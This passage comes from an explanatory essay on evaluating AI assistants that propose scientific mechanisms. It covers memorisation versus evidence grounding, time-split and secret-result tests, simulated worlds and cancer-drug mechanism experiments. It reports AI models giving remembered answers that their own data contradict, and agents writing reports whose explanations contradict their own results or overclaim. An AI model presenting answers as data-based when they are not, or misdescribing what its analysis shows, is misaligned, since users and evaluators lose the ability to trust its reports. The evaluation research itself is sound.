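One of these benchmarks comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and the entries the benchmark omitted are still available. When Li restored them, one of 15 comparisons between programs reversed on the main measure. The reversal disappeared when Li weighted the omitted entries to have the same number of links as the others, so it apparently depended on how rare they were. The omissions left most rankings unchanged in this case, but finding that out required testing the omitted entries.

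### Getting answers for neglected cases

Testing a random sample of the proposals that the database doesn't cover avoids these assumptions. In the example, the sample should come mainly from the proposals about little-studied genes, which make up 80% of the list but have only four gold answers.

Suppose experts and laboratories establish the correct mechanism for 48 randomly chosen proposals out of the 796 uncovered ones in this group, and find that the assistant got 12 right. The score is still 25%, but the interval narrows from 5–70% to 15–39%. If we again treat the 81% for well-studied genes as exact, the range for precision over the full list narrows from 20–72% to about 28–47%.

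The evaluator must choose the sample without regard to which proposals look promising or easy to test, and must not drop the difficult ones later. If the assistant was right about 10 of the 48 sampled proposals and wrong about 28, and nobody could settle the other 10, its score in the sample would be between 21% and 42%, depending on how many of the unsettled proposals were true. Leaving those out would give 26%, but this assumes that mechanisms that are hard to establish are as likely to be true as the others.

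## Did the assistant work the mechanism out or remember it?

Every gold answer has already been published, which gives the 40 covered drug-disease pairs one more advantage over the other 960. Language models train on text that includes scientific papers and reference works, so a model has probably seen many gold answers before an evaluator asks for them. This is especially likely for answers from DrugMechDB, because its curators work from summaries of established knowledge. Weighting the gold answers by how well studied their genes are doesn't remove the problem, because the answers about little-studied genes also come from published sources.

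An assistant that remembers how imatinib works gives its user a correct answer, but remembering becomes a problem when an evaluator uses the score to predict how the assistant will do on mechanisms that nobody has published. Suppose the assistant remembers the answers for 20 of the 40 pairs and works out the other 20 with a 50% success rate. It will match 30 of the 40 gold answers, a precision of 75%. On unpublished mechanisms, its precision will be 50%, even if the 40 pairs are otherwise typical of the list.

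### Changing the evidence

One way to find out whether an answer came from the evidence is to change the evidence and ask again. If the answer changes too, it has *evidence grounding*. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured this property for assistants that analyze biological data.

The starting point was BAISBench, a benchmark with 193 multiple-choice questions based on the conclusions of 41 published studies that measured which genes are active in individual cells. An assistant receives a question, some background and the study's data files, and writes code to analyze the data. Each question concerns a single fact, such as which gene marks a type of cell, so it is closer to one step of a mechanism than to a whole mechanism.

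Zhang and Li found 22 questions that could be answered with a single statistic calculated from the data. For four of them, the data did not support the gold answer. In one case the gene in question was missing from the files, and in another a different gene marked the cells more strongly. An assistant would get full marks on such a question by remembering the paper but could lose them by analyzing the data carefully. Zhang and Li dropped these four and kept 18 questions from 13 studies.

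They then made three altered versions of the data for each question. One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the gold answer is PECAM1:

| Version of the data | What Zhang and Li changed | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | PECAM1 |
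| Evidence kept | Shuffled the cells and genes, renamed the cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None |
| Evidence reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

For each version, they recalculated the statistic to confirm that the change had worked. During development, one assistant detected a swap because a compressed file still contained an old file name, so they passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues.

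### Evidence-grounded accuracy

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA) gives credit for a correct answer only if the assistant also responds properly to both changes. Let *a* be its answer on the original data, *a*₋ its answer after the evidence is gone, and *a*ᵣ its answer on the reversed data. If *c* is the gold answer and *c*′ is the option that the reversed data support, then

$$\text{EGA} = P\big[\,a = c \ \text{ and } \ (a_{-} \neq a \ \text{ or the assistant says the data cannot decide}) \ \text{ and } \ a_r = c'\,\big].$$

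On the tendon question, six assistants made 16 runs and answered PECAM1 every time on the original data, for an accuracy of 100%. With PECAM1 deleted, they still chose it every time, although in three runs the assistant said the answer couldn't be determined from the data. With the values swapped, they switched to PAX7 in five runs. Only three runs met all the conditions, so EGA was 3/16, or 19%.

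Over all 18 questions, three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) were correct 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with only the question and the background. Their EGA was 41%.

The answers were stable. They agreed 98% of the time after shuffling and renaming, the same rate as when the same assistant ran twice on the same files. But the models mostly failed to respond when Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, and their answers still earned 77% of full credit under the benchmark's scoring. In only 35% of these runs did a model say that the data couldn't decide, and in 84% of those it gave the gold answer anyway. On the reversed data, the models followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

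The least accurate assistant, Haiku 4.5, was also the most responsive, with 87% accuracy and an EGA of 56%. Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly, but their EGA was 31% and 33%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but didn't say that anything was missing. Every assistant scored between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of EGA that requires the assistant to say so.

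### Is it wrong to keep the original answer?

On a question about RHO, the gene for the light-sensing protein in the eye's rod cells, Sonnet 5 was given reversed data in which RHO was most active in cone cells. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. A biologist might reasonably suspect a labeling error too if PAX7, a well-known marker of muscle stem cells, appeared to mark the lining of blood vessels. Sonnet's suspicion was correct, since Zhang and Li had moved the values, but its answer counts against it in EGA.

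Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that the models were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that would not surprise a biologist, such as a different mix of cell types (67%). Justified suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. EGA is still best understood as measuring whether the answer depended on the data, and a low value doesn't mean the assistant's conclusions about biology were wrong.

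The multiple-choice format also explains some of the results. After PECAM1 was removed from the files, Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". The other three genes are known markers of other cells, so elimination is a sound way to answer the multiple-choice question, but it provides no evidence about PECAM1 in these cells. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. With this option, credit for the gold answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. An assistant proposing a mechanism should therefore always be free to answer "unknown".

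Automated judges did not solve the problem. Zhang and Li showed a judge the gold answer and a condensed record of each run, including the code and its output. When they compared runs on reversed data, only 12% of the time did the judge give a higher score to the run that followed the data. This rose to 83% after they told the judge that matching the gold answer wasn't enough and the analysis had to support the conclusion.

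### What happened when the gene names disappeared

The models might have ignored the reversed evidence because they couldn't analyze it, or because they already had an answer in mind. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the text. The Claude models' results were:

| | Gene names shown | Gene names hidden |
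|---|---|---|
| Correct with the data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without the data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after the evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options when the models didn't have the data, but hardly changed when they did, so they could do the analysis. They also followed the reversed evidence nearly every time, which suggests that remembered facts about the genes had been overriding what they found in the files.

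One result fits this explanation less well. In the main experiment, the models followed the reversed data in 62% of runs on questions they could answer without data, and in 57% of runs on questions they couldn't. If remembering were the whole explanation, the first figure should be lower than the second. The codes also removed other clues that names provide, so competition from memory is probably an important cause but perhaps not the only one.

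The table also shows that a low EGA does not estimate how an assistant will do on new cases. EGA was 39% with gene names shown, yet the same models answered 91% of the questions correctly from the data when the genes were coded and they could remember almost nothing. Their 94% score on named genes is weak evidence that they can analyze data, because they could have reached most of it without the data. The 91% score on coded genes is much better evidence, at least for questions that one statistic can decide.

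### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Li also prove that nobody can establish evidence grounding from a single run, however closely they examine it. Any run in which an assistant analyzed the original data and answered correctly could have come from an assistant that would change its answer on reversed data or from one that would not. The evaluator has the same record in both cases and must give the same grade, although only the first assistant's answer depends on the data.

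The proof shows what is possible, but not how often assistants behave like the second one. A record can still provide strong hints, especially when the assistant writes that it chose an answer by elimination. It can also rule out evidence grounding, for instance by showing that the assistant never opened the files. But confirming evidence grounding takes at least one more run with different evidence. Mohan and Karaletsos relied on the same principle when they altered links in known drug mechanisms.

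The experiment covers only 18 questions, because Zhang and Li had to build and check each altered file by hand. With so few questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%, and Sonnet's runs from 30% to 74%, so the experiment can't reliably rank the two. The questions also come from one benchmark, and only 22 of its 193 questions were simple enough to be candidates. An assistant might depend more on its data when the question has no familiar answer, or less when the analysis is harder.

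### Testing on results that came later

Many proposed mechanisms come from reading the literature, so there may be no data file to alter. An evaluator can instead ask about results that appeared after the model's training data ended. TruthHypo and the CAFA contests use this kind of time split.

Results often become available before their official date. Scientists present findings at conferences, post preprints and file patents before a journal publishes the paper. A database's dates can mislead too, as with the "post-dictions" that Gillis and Pavlidis found in the first CAFA contest. If software missed a relationship stated in a 2019 paper and first detected it in a 2024 paper, the database will show it as new in 2024.

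The assistant may also have seen the answer if its developers updated the model after its stated training cutoff. If it can search the web, it can find the paper, so the evaluator has to block every source newer than the cutoff, including reviews and news articles that describe the result.

Even a modest leak can inflate an assistant's score. Suppose an assistant answers 60% of the later questions correctly, but a fifth of the answers had leaked and it remembered all of them. Its success rate on the questions whose answers hadn't leaked is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 50%. An evaluator can look for such leaks by comparing scores on results from before and after the cutoff. A sharp drop suggests that remembering raised the earlier score, but recent questions may also be harder because researchers answered the easy ones first.

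This method works poorly with DrugMechDB. Because its curators rely on secondary sources, an entry added this year may describe a mechanism that pharmacologists have known for decades. The evaluator would have to date each discovery separately, and for a recently trained model very few mechanisms would be new enough to use.

### A question whose answer was still secret

Unpublished results avoid the problem of dates, as long as the researchers have kept them secret. The best-known test of this kind involves Co-Scientist, an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses several specialized agents to generate hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. Checking its proposals about leukemia drugs and liver disease required new laboratory tests, but the experiments behind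 the unpublished results had already been done.

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that carries its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. One family of these elements, called cf-PICIs, has genes for its own heads but none for tails. The researchers wanted to know how the same elements had reached many bacterial species.

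Their experiments provided the answer, which He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) later published in *Cell*. Infected cells release heads that contain the element's DNA but have no tails. Outside the cell, these heads attach to loose tails from various phages, including some that infect other species. The element can then enter whichever bacteria the tail fits.

Before publication, the researchers gave Co-Scientist their research question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* reports that it returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one, that the elements use tails from diverse phages, matched the unpublished result. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. The researchers had kept the finding confidential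 because they wanted to patent it, so the model is unlikely to have had access to it.

### How much of the answer was already in print?

An assistant can't remember a finding that was kept secret, but it can remember facts from which someone could infer it. In this case, phage biologists had long known that tails determine which bacteria a phage infects and that infected cells make surplus tails. Decades earlier, researchers had mixed heads from one damaged phage with tails from another and obtained infectious particles. The blog post *ay ay ay ai* adds that the laboratory already knew that other phages supplied the tails that cf-PICIs need. The remaining step was to realize that the tails could come from phages of many different species.

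Penadés largely accepts this. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, he says that all the pieces were available, which made the question ideal for the test. He replies that the specialists had the same pieces for years and still missed the answer. They assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle with a head and a tail, so they never looked for loose heads. He thinks Co-Scientist did not share that assumption. He also says that the researchers gave the same material to other AI systems and that none proposed the mechanism.

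This is a good reply to the claim that the answer was obvious. It also shows that Co-Scientist combined published facts in a way the experts had not, which is different from both remembering the finding and working it out from experimental data.

Co-Scientist's proposal was also much less complete than the researchers' explanation. It identified the central link, but Penadés says that it left out how and when the heads and tails meet, and that when he pressed it for those steps, "the reply was crap". It did suggest studying two important parts, the adapter and connector proteins that join the head to the tail. The laboratory had already found that swapping these proteins changes which tails a head can use.

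The researchers had also experimented on the bacteria, which Co-Scientist could not do. A student removed dormant phages from a strain of *E. coli* one at a time. Removing one of them stopped the element from spreading, although it still became active inside the cell. The team therefore suspected that one phage could activate the element while another provided the tails.

There are two other reasons for caution. An introduction and a reference list written by people who know the answer can point toward it without stating it. And this was a single question, which Penadés chose after Co-Scientist had impressed Costa with its answers on another topic. If we treated it as a random sample of one, the Wilson interval for Co-Scientist's success rate would run from 21% to 100%. A convincing test would need dozens of secret results, chosen before anyone saw the assistant's answers, with every failure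 reported. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) explains that such tests are attractive despite these problems because confirming a new hypothesis from the beginning can take decades.

### Worlds that the experimenter invents

An assistant can't remember a mechanism that didn't exist until the test began. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a simulated laboratory where crystals have properties such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. For each test, a program randomly sets which properties affect which others, and by how much. In most tests, each affected property is a constant plus a weighted sum of its causes.

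The model receives some measurements and can run a limited number of experiments on one crystal. Each experiment shifts the baseline of one property while leaving the other influences on it in place. The model must then predict the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same rules, and state the causal graph and the equation for the frequency. Yang and colleagues can therefore score the prediction and the mechanism separately.

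The two scores can differ widely. In worlds with six variables, GPT-5.2 (at its high reasoning setting) predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from measurements alone, but its F1 score for the arrows in the causal graph was 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while its F1 score rose to 0.80.

A model can predict correctly without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a crystal's frequency equals its temperature plus three times its conductivity. Anyone who can read both properties on the second crystal can calculate its frequency, whether or not temperature affects conductivity. But heating the crystal by one degree raises the frequency by 1 if temperature has no effect on conductivity, and by 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 if each degree raises conductivity by 2. Someone who wants to change the frequency therefore needs the full graph.

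Whether the model chose its own experiments also mattered. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a ready-made series of informative experiments in worlds with four variables, its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but it recovered the graph less accurately than when it chose its own. The models also did poorly with experiments alone, without some initial measurements to narrow the possibilities.

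Many failures came from stopping too early. The models typically left about half of their experiments unused, and in failed runs the final explanation often contradicted measurements they had already made. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its explanation against its own data raised its accuracy in the four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. That is about six more correct answers across about 50 worlds, so the gain could be partly due to chance, but the check takes little effort and would be just as easy to add for a real mechanism.

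### Repairing damaged pathways

In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) changed real mechanisms instead of inventing new ones. They took 20 human pathways from Reactome, a curated database of biological reactions, and planted errors equal in number to 10% to 40% of the steps. Some errors replaced a protein with a wrong one, some reversed a relationship, and others added a step that didn't belong. A language model drafted the errors, and two experts corrected the drafts. An assistant then had to repair each pathway without damaging the correct steps.

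The researchers compared several ways of using GPT-4o. Their own method, the Hypothesis Game, has the model revise a pathway in small steps, such as removing a statement, adding a connection or debating a claim. It removed more of the planted errors than the other methods and preserved more of the correct content than ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. With every method, irrelevant steps were easiest to remove and wrong proteins hardest, probably because a sentence with the wrong protein still reads naturally.

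Since the pathways are real and public, a model could repair them by remembering the originals. The test therefore measures whether an assistant can find errors but doesn't show that it can work out a mechanism. Success also depends on starting from a mostly correct pathway. The results were much worse when Dobrowolska and colleagues asked for whole pathways from little more than a reworded title. On 20 other pathways, the Hypothesis Game named 46% of the right molecules, and only 26% of the molecules it named were right. Both figures cover only the names, and a pathway can contain the right molecules but connect them wrongly.

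### What success in an invented world does not show

Yang and colleagues describe CausaLab as a controlled stress test and warn against treating it as evidence that an assistant is ready for real science. Its worlds have three to seven variables. CausaLab gives the model the name of every measured property, the general form of the equations, and the result of each experiment immediately. A biologist studying a disease may not know which of thousands of proteins matter, and many of them will be impossible to measure or to change one at a time. Doing well in CausaLab is no evidence that an assistant can choose the right variables.

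An assistant's failure in an invented world is also hard to interpret. Scientists use what they already know to discard implausible explanations, and a test that makes this knowledge useless could underestimate an assistant that uses it well.

An answer can depend on the evidence and still be wrong. Zhang and Li also tested four problems with simulated genetic data. In one of them, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference between patients and healthy controls as 1.87, and as −1.87 after the researchers swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the estimate changed sign correctly but was the wrong size both times.

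Finally, an assistant that can reason from evidence may not do so when a familiar answer is available. Zhang and Li's models followed the reversed data 93% of the time when the genes had meaningless codes, but only 58% when the same genes had their usual names. An invented world resembles the coded version, but a laboratory asking about a real drug will always use the names.

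## Does a successful experiment show that the mechanism is right?

Suppose an assistant proposes that a drug kills cancer cells by blocking a certain protein. A researcher adds the drug to the cells, and they die. This is an *outcome test*, because it checks only whether the predicted effect occurs. The drug could have killed them by blocking a different protein, so the result is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

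A *mechanism test* interferes with a step in the proposed chain and checks whether the effect changes as it should if the mechanism is right. In this case, the researcher could delete the gene for the protein and add the drug again. If the cells still die, the drug doesn't need that protein to kill them.

### Ten cancer drugs that worked without their targets

Jason Sheltzer's laboratory discovered by accident how often this distinction matters. In Wang's *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*, an interview published by the US National Cancer Institute, Sheltzer recalls that his team was looking for genes that aggressive cancers need. To check their method, the researchers first disabled MELK, a gene whose importance seemed well established. Earlier studies had called it essential for cancer growth, and a drug in clinical trials was supposed to block it. The cells kept growing without MELK,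 and for a long time the team assumed the experiment had gone wrong.

*CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017) reports that all 13 cancer cell lines tested could grow without MELK, the protein that a drug in clinical trials was meant to block. The drug did stop cells from dividing, but by blocking something else.

The laboratory then tested ten more drugs, as Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) describe in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*. Five of the drugs' six supposed targets were proteins that cancer cells were thought to need. The sixth was caspase-3, a protein involved in cell death that the drug PAC-1 was thought to activate. The researchers used CRISPR to disable the gene for each target, then gave the drugs to the edited cells. Cells lacking any of the five proteins grew normally,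 and removing a drug's target did not make the drug less effective. According to The Hospitalist, all ten drugs killed cells in every edited line the researchers tested.

The earlier outcome tests correctly showed that the drugs killed cancer cells. An AI-proposed drug that kills cells in a dish has passed the same kind of test.

Some of the earlier evidence came from tests of the mechanism. Researchers had used RNA interference, which lowers a gene's activity by destroying the messages that cells copy from it. But it can also destroy messages from other genes. The MELK paper cites a search for genes that control cell division, in which the RNA interference behind all of the top 34 candidates had lowered the activity of the same unintended gene, MAD2.

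For one of the ten drugs, OTS964, Lin and colleagues also found the real target. Its developers had designed it to block a kinase called PBK, but it worked equally well in cells without PBK. Lin's team grew cancer cells in the drug until some became resistant. Every resistant line had a mutation in the gene for another kinase, CDK11. When the team put these mutations into cells that had never been exposed to the drug, those cells became resistant too.

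The ten drugs are not a random sample, so these results don't show how often researchers are wrong about a drug's target. Sheltzer also points out that the experiments tested only whether cells could multiply in a dish. A deleted protein might still help a tumor in other ways, such as by building a blood supply.

### Which experiments test a mechanism?

Six types of experiment are especially useful. Each can exclude a different error:

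| Experiment | What a positive result excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | The effect doesn't depend on this cause | The tool may have damaged something else |
| Supply the cause | The cause can't produce the effect | Unnatural amounts may do what normal amounts don't |
| Restore the cause after removing it | Accidental damage produced the effect | How the cause leads to the effect |
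| Give cells a drug-resistant version of the target | The drug produces the effect without acting on this target | What happens after the drug binds |
| Measure the order of events | The supposed cause is a consequence | An earlier event may have caused both |
| Test a prediction on which rival mechanisms differ | Rivals that predicted something else | Rivals that nobody has considered |

Order in time is the weakest of these on its own. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Supplying the proposed cause can also mislead. BCR-ABL1 gave mice leukemia when a virus delivered the gene, but not when the gene was under its natural controls.

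Earlier studies disagreed about whether cancer cells need the protein CDK11 or whether it restrains their growth. Julian, Crozier and colleagues (2025), in *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers*, tested CDK11 with several of the other experiments. They disabled CDK11 in some of the cells in a dish and marked those cells with a fluorescent protein. The fluorescent cells gradually disappeared, which suggested that cancer cells need CDK11.

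CRISPR might have damaged another gene, so the researchers repeated the experiment in cells with an extra copy of the CDK11 gene that CRISPR could not recognize. These cells survived. Cells whose extra copy had its kinase activity disabled did not, so the cells evidently need CDK11's enzyme activity.

PBK was easy to rule out because cells live without it, but cells without CDK11 die whether or not they get OTS964, so removing CDK11 can't show whether the drug acts through it. Julian and colleagues instead gave cells a version of CDK11 with one changed amino acid, which keeps working in the presence of the drug. These cells survived a dose of OTS964 that would otherwise have killed them. When the researchers also disabled this version's kinase activity, the protection disappeared.

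Sheltzer credits the approach to Charles Sawyers, who traced imatinib resistance in leukemia patients to mutations that stopped the drug from binding to BCR-ABL.

Knowing the target did not explain the steps that followed. *Therapeutic potential of CDK11 in cancer* (Blazek, 2023) describes the later discovery that OTS964 prevents cells from activating the spliceosome, the machinery that cuts unneeded stretches out of RNA messages.

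Julian and colleagues also tested two explanations for a side effect of OTS964, which reduced the activity of the DNA-repair gene BRCA1 about tenfold. The drug might have done this directly by blocking CDK11, or indirectly by stopping cell division, since BRCA1's activity also depends on whether a cell is dividing. The researchers stopped the cells from dividing with another drug, palbociclib, and then added OTS964. If stopping division explained the whole drop, OTS964 should have had no further effect, but the two drugs together reduced BRCA1 activity more than either did alone.

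The argument assumes that palbociclib had already stopped nearly all the cells from dividing. If some were still dividing, OTS964 could have lowered BRCA1 by stopping those too. But the researchers had other evidence for the direct explanation. When they reduced CDK11, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA carried less of an activating chemical mark at BRCA1 and several other repair genes.

### Testing one proposal from start to finish

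Suppose an assistant proposes that drug D, an old treatment for parasites, could reduce liver scarring. According to the proposal, D blocks enzyme E, which normally switches on the gene for collagen, the main material in scars. A laboratory adds D to scar-forming cells, and collagen falls to 40% of its normal level.

This outcome fits at least three explanations. D may work by blocking E, as the assistant proposed. E may have nothing to do with collagen. Or E may matter for collagen while D lowers it through another protein. The following invented figures show how much collagen the cells would make under each explanation, as a percentage of the normal level:

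| Experiment | D works by blocking E | E has no role | E matters, but D acts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cells, with D | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| E deleted, without D | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| E deleted, with D | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Extra E, without D | Over 100 | 100 | Over 100 |
| Drug-resistant E, with D | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The laboratory begins by deleting E. If collagen stays at 100, the proposal is wrong. If it falls to 40, the assistant was right that E matters, but the drug could still work through another protein. If it does, adding D to the edited cells should reduce the remaining collagen by a further 60%, to 16. This comparison can fail if cells always make some minimum amount of collagen, because D then can't lower it further by any route.

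Next, the laboratory supplies extra E and checks whether collagen rises. If it doesn't, that would count against the proposal but not disprove it, because the cells may already have as much E as they can use. Restoring E to the edited cells should bring collagen back to 100, while an inactive form of E should leave it at 40. If the working form also fails to restore collagen, the editing tool may have damaged something else.

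The drug-resistant version of E is the most informative test of the drug itself. If collagen stays at 100 when D is present, D must have been working through E. If collagen still falls to 40, and the laboratory has confirmed that this version of E resists the drug, D works some other way.

To check the order of events, the laboratory measures E's activity and the amount of collagen at intervals after adding D. If collagen falls before E's activity does, the change in E's activity can't have caused the drop in collagen.

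A rival explanation could also fit the results of all these tests. E might protect finished collagen from being broken down, instead of switching on the collagen gene. Deleting, restoring or protecting E would have the same effect on collagen either way. But when the laboratory adds D, the RNA copied from the collagen gene should fall if E switches on the gene and stay the same if E only protects the protein.

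Even if D passes every test, the laboratory has established only how it lowers collagen in a dish. The last link, that less collagen makes the liver healthier, still needs tests in animals and patients.

### Right results with wrong explanations in a simulated detector

Experiments in a computer simulation are easy to repeat under different conditions. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, used a simulation to test whether AI agents understood their own results. It contained a light detector buried in ice, and the agents had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons.

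A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the detector receives a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, and their light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within about one nanosecond of the first is therefore a good way to tell the two apart. When the particle's path is 10 or 20 meters from the detector, this share is about twice as large for muons.

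Eulig ran 28 episodes. In each, an agent ran simulations, analyzed the results and wrote a report without human help. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed four each. Eulig then counted the reports in which the claimed result held up on the agent's own data, but the explanation contradicted those data or claimed to apply more widely than they allowed:

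| What the prompt contained | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Only the research question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and a five-step procedure, including a step for challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the good measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two measures to compare, with a false claim about one of them | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

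The three Claude agents in the first row made the same mistake. They used a window covering the first 20% to 25% of the time between each event's first and last photons, so the window was longer for longer events. At 10 meters, this window contained 92% of the photons from electrons and 69% of those from muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produced a sharper first burst.

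The true reason was that electron events had more photons, typically 114 compared with 14 for muon events, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Suppose nearly all of an event's photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds but one arrives after 100. The first quarter of the event then lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the photons, however gradual the first burst was. When Eulig applied a fixed window of one nanosecond to the same events, the window contained 37% of the muon photons and 17% of the electron photons, the opposite of what the agents' explanation implied.

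An agent can test someone else's claim properly and then fail to test its own. In the episode with a false claim, the Claude agent checked the claim against its data and correctly rejected it. It then preferred another measure, the spread of the arrival times, and claimed that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 meters was 6.7 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.5 for electrons.

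The zero for Claude in the second row is less impressive than it looks. Three of those five agents gave up on arrival times and counted photons instead, and a fourth combined several measurements. A report that did not explain its choice of measure could not be counted as having a wrong explanation. Across all 28 episodes, 21 reports gave an explanation, and 7 of those had a correct result but a wrong explanation.

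### Running the claim again under changed conditions

Eulig proposes a simple check for such errors. The evaluator uses the agent's explanation to predict the result under a condition that the agent did not use to justify the explanation, then compares the prediction with data from that condition.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that photons from electrons should be more spread out in time than photons from muons at every distance. This was true at 10 meters (5.7 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.7 for muons), but at 25 meters the muon photons were more spread out (8.8 nanoseconds, compared with 6.6 for electrons). The agent already had these figures, so it could have caught the error without running anything new. A biologist could use the same check by writing down what a mechanism predicts in a second type of cell, or at another dose, before doing the experiment.

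The check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig caught the other three by recalculating the results with the good measure, which is possible only when someone already knows the good measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new episodes.

A mechanism that passes may still be wrong, because it may fail under a condition nobody has tried. A correct mechanism can also fail by chance. At 25 meters, the detector received only about four photons per event, and even the good measure put the particles in the wrong order in 11 of 26 runs. One contradiction the check caught was a chance result that disappeared when Eulig combined data from several runs. The evaluator needs enough data at the new condition before rejecting a mechanism.

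The sample is too small to show how common wrong explanations are. If we treat the episodes as random samples, the 95% Wilson intervals for the rate are 8% to 42% for Claude and 14% to 69% for Gemini. The rates also depend on the mix of prompts that Eulig chose. Eulig alone classified the reports, and some of the decisions are debatable. For instance, the three Claude agents that used the wrong window each presented a different measure as their main result. All the episodes concern one simulated detector, and newer models have replaced all three that Eulig tested. Eulig claims only that such failures happen, and the paper's examples are detailed enough to establish that.

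### Is a useful result enough without an explanation?

Sheltzer accepts that a working drug is valuable even if no one can explain it. If a drug of unknown mechanism shrinks tumors and prolongs patients' lives, he told Wang, "that's terrific". Eulig similarly accepts that checking only a method's results is reasonable when people will use it under the same conditions in which they tested it.

The explanation matters when conditions change. Sheltzer's example is choosing a treatment based on the mutations in a patient's tumor. A doctor who believed that OTS964 worked by blocking PBK might give it to patients whose tumors make a lot of PBK, but there would be no reason to expect those patients to benefit most. Once Julian and colleagues knew that the target was CDK11, they could look for tumors with low levels of CDK11. They found that cancers missing one copy of the chromosome 1 region that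 contains the CDK11 genes were more sensitive to the drug.

Other researchers have used the corrected mechanism too. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* (2026) reports giving OTS964 to mice with a rare kidney cancer because the drug blocks CDK11. Treated mice survived a median of 46.5 days, compared with 37 days for untreated mice, with ten mice in each group. This is another outcome test, so it doesn't show that the mice lived longer because the drug blocked CDK11.

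A correct mechanism can also be the reason a drug is harmful. Julian and colleagues developed a more suitable CDK11 inhibitor, MEL-495R, and engineered mice in which they could tell whether its side effects came from blocking CDK11 or from acting on other proteins. Much of the harm came from blocking CDK11. Chemists can often redesign a drug to avoid other proteins, but that wouldn't remove the harm caused by blocking its target. An outcome test alone would have shown that the drug was toxic but not why, and the developers might have spent years trying to improve it.

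Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter genetic tests could reduce the number of ineffective drugs that reach patients. They note that 97% of the pairings of a drug with a cancer type that enter clinical trials never win US approval. Better mechanism tests would probably help, but a drug with a well-established mechanism can still fail, as MEL-495R did.

### Why one positive experiment is not a gold answer

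A well-designed test of a mechanism can still give a result that nobody else can reproduce. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published in 2010–2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. One obstacle was that the data needed to plan a replication were publicly available for just 4 of the 193 experiments.

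In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared replications with the original experiments by several criteria, such as whether the new effect was statistically significant and in the same direction. Among positive effects reported as numbers, 39 of 97 (40%) met at least three of five criteria. When findings of no effect were included, 51 of 112 (46%) did. The median positive effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

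Chance alone is unlikely to explain why only 43% of the positive effects were statistically significant again in the replications. If the replications had been consistent with the original experiments, about 87% should have been.

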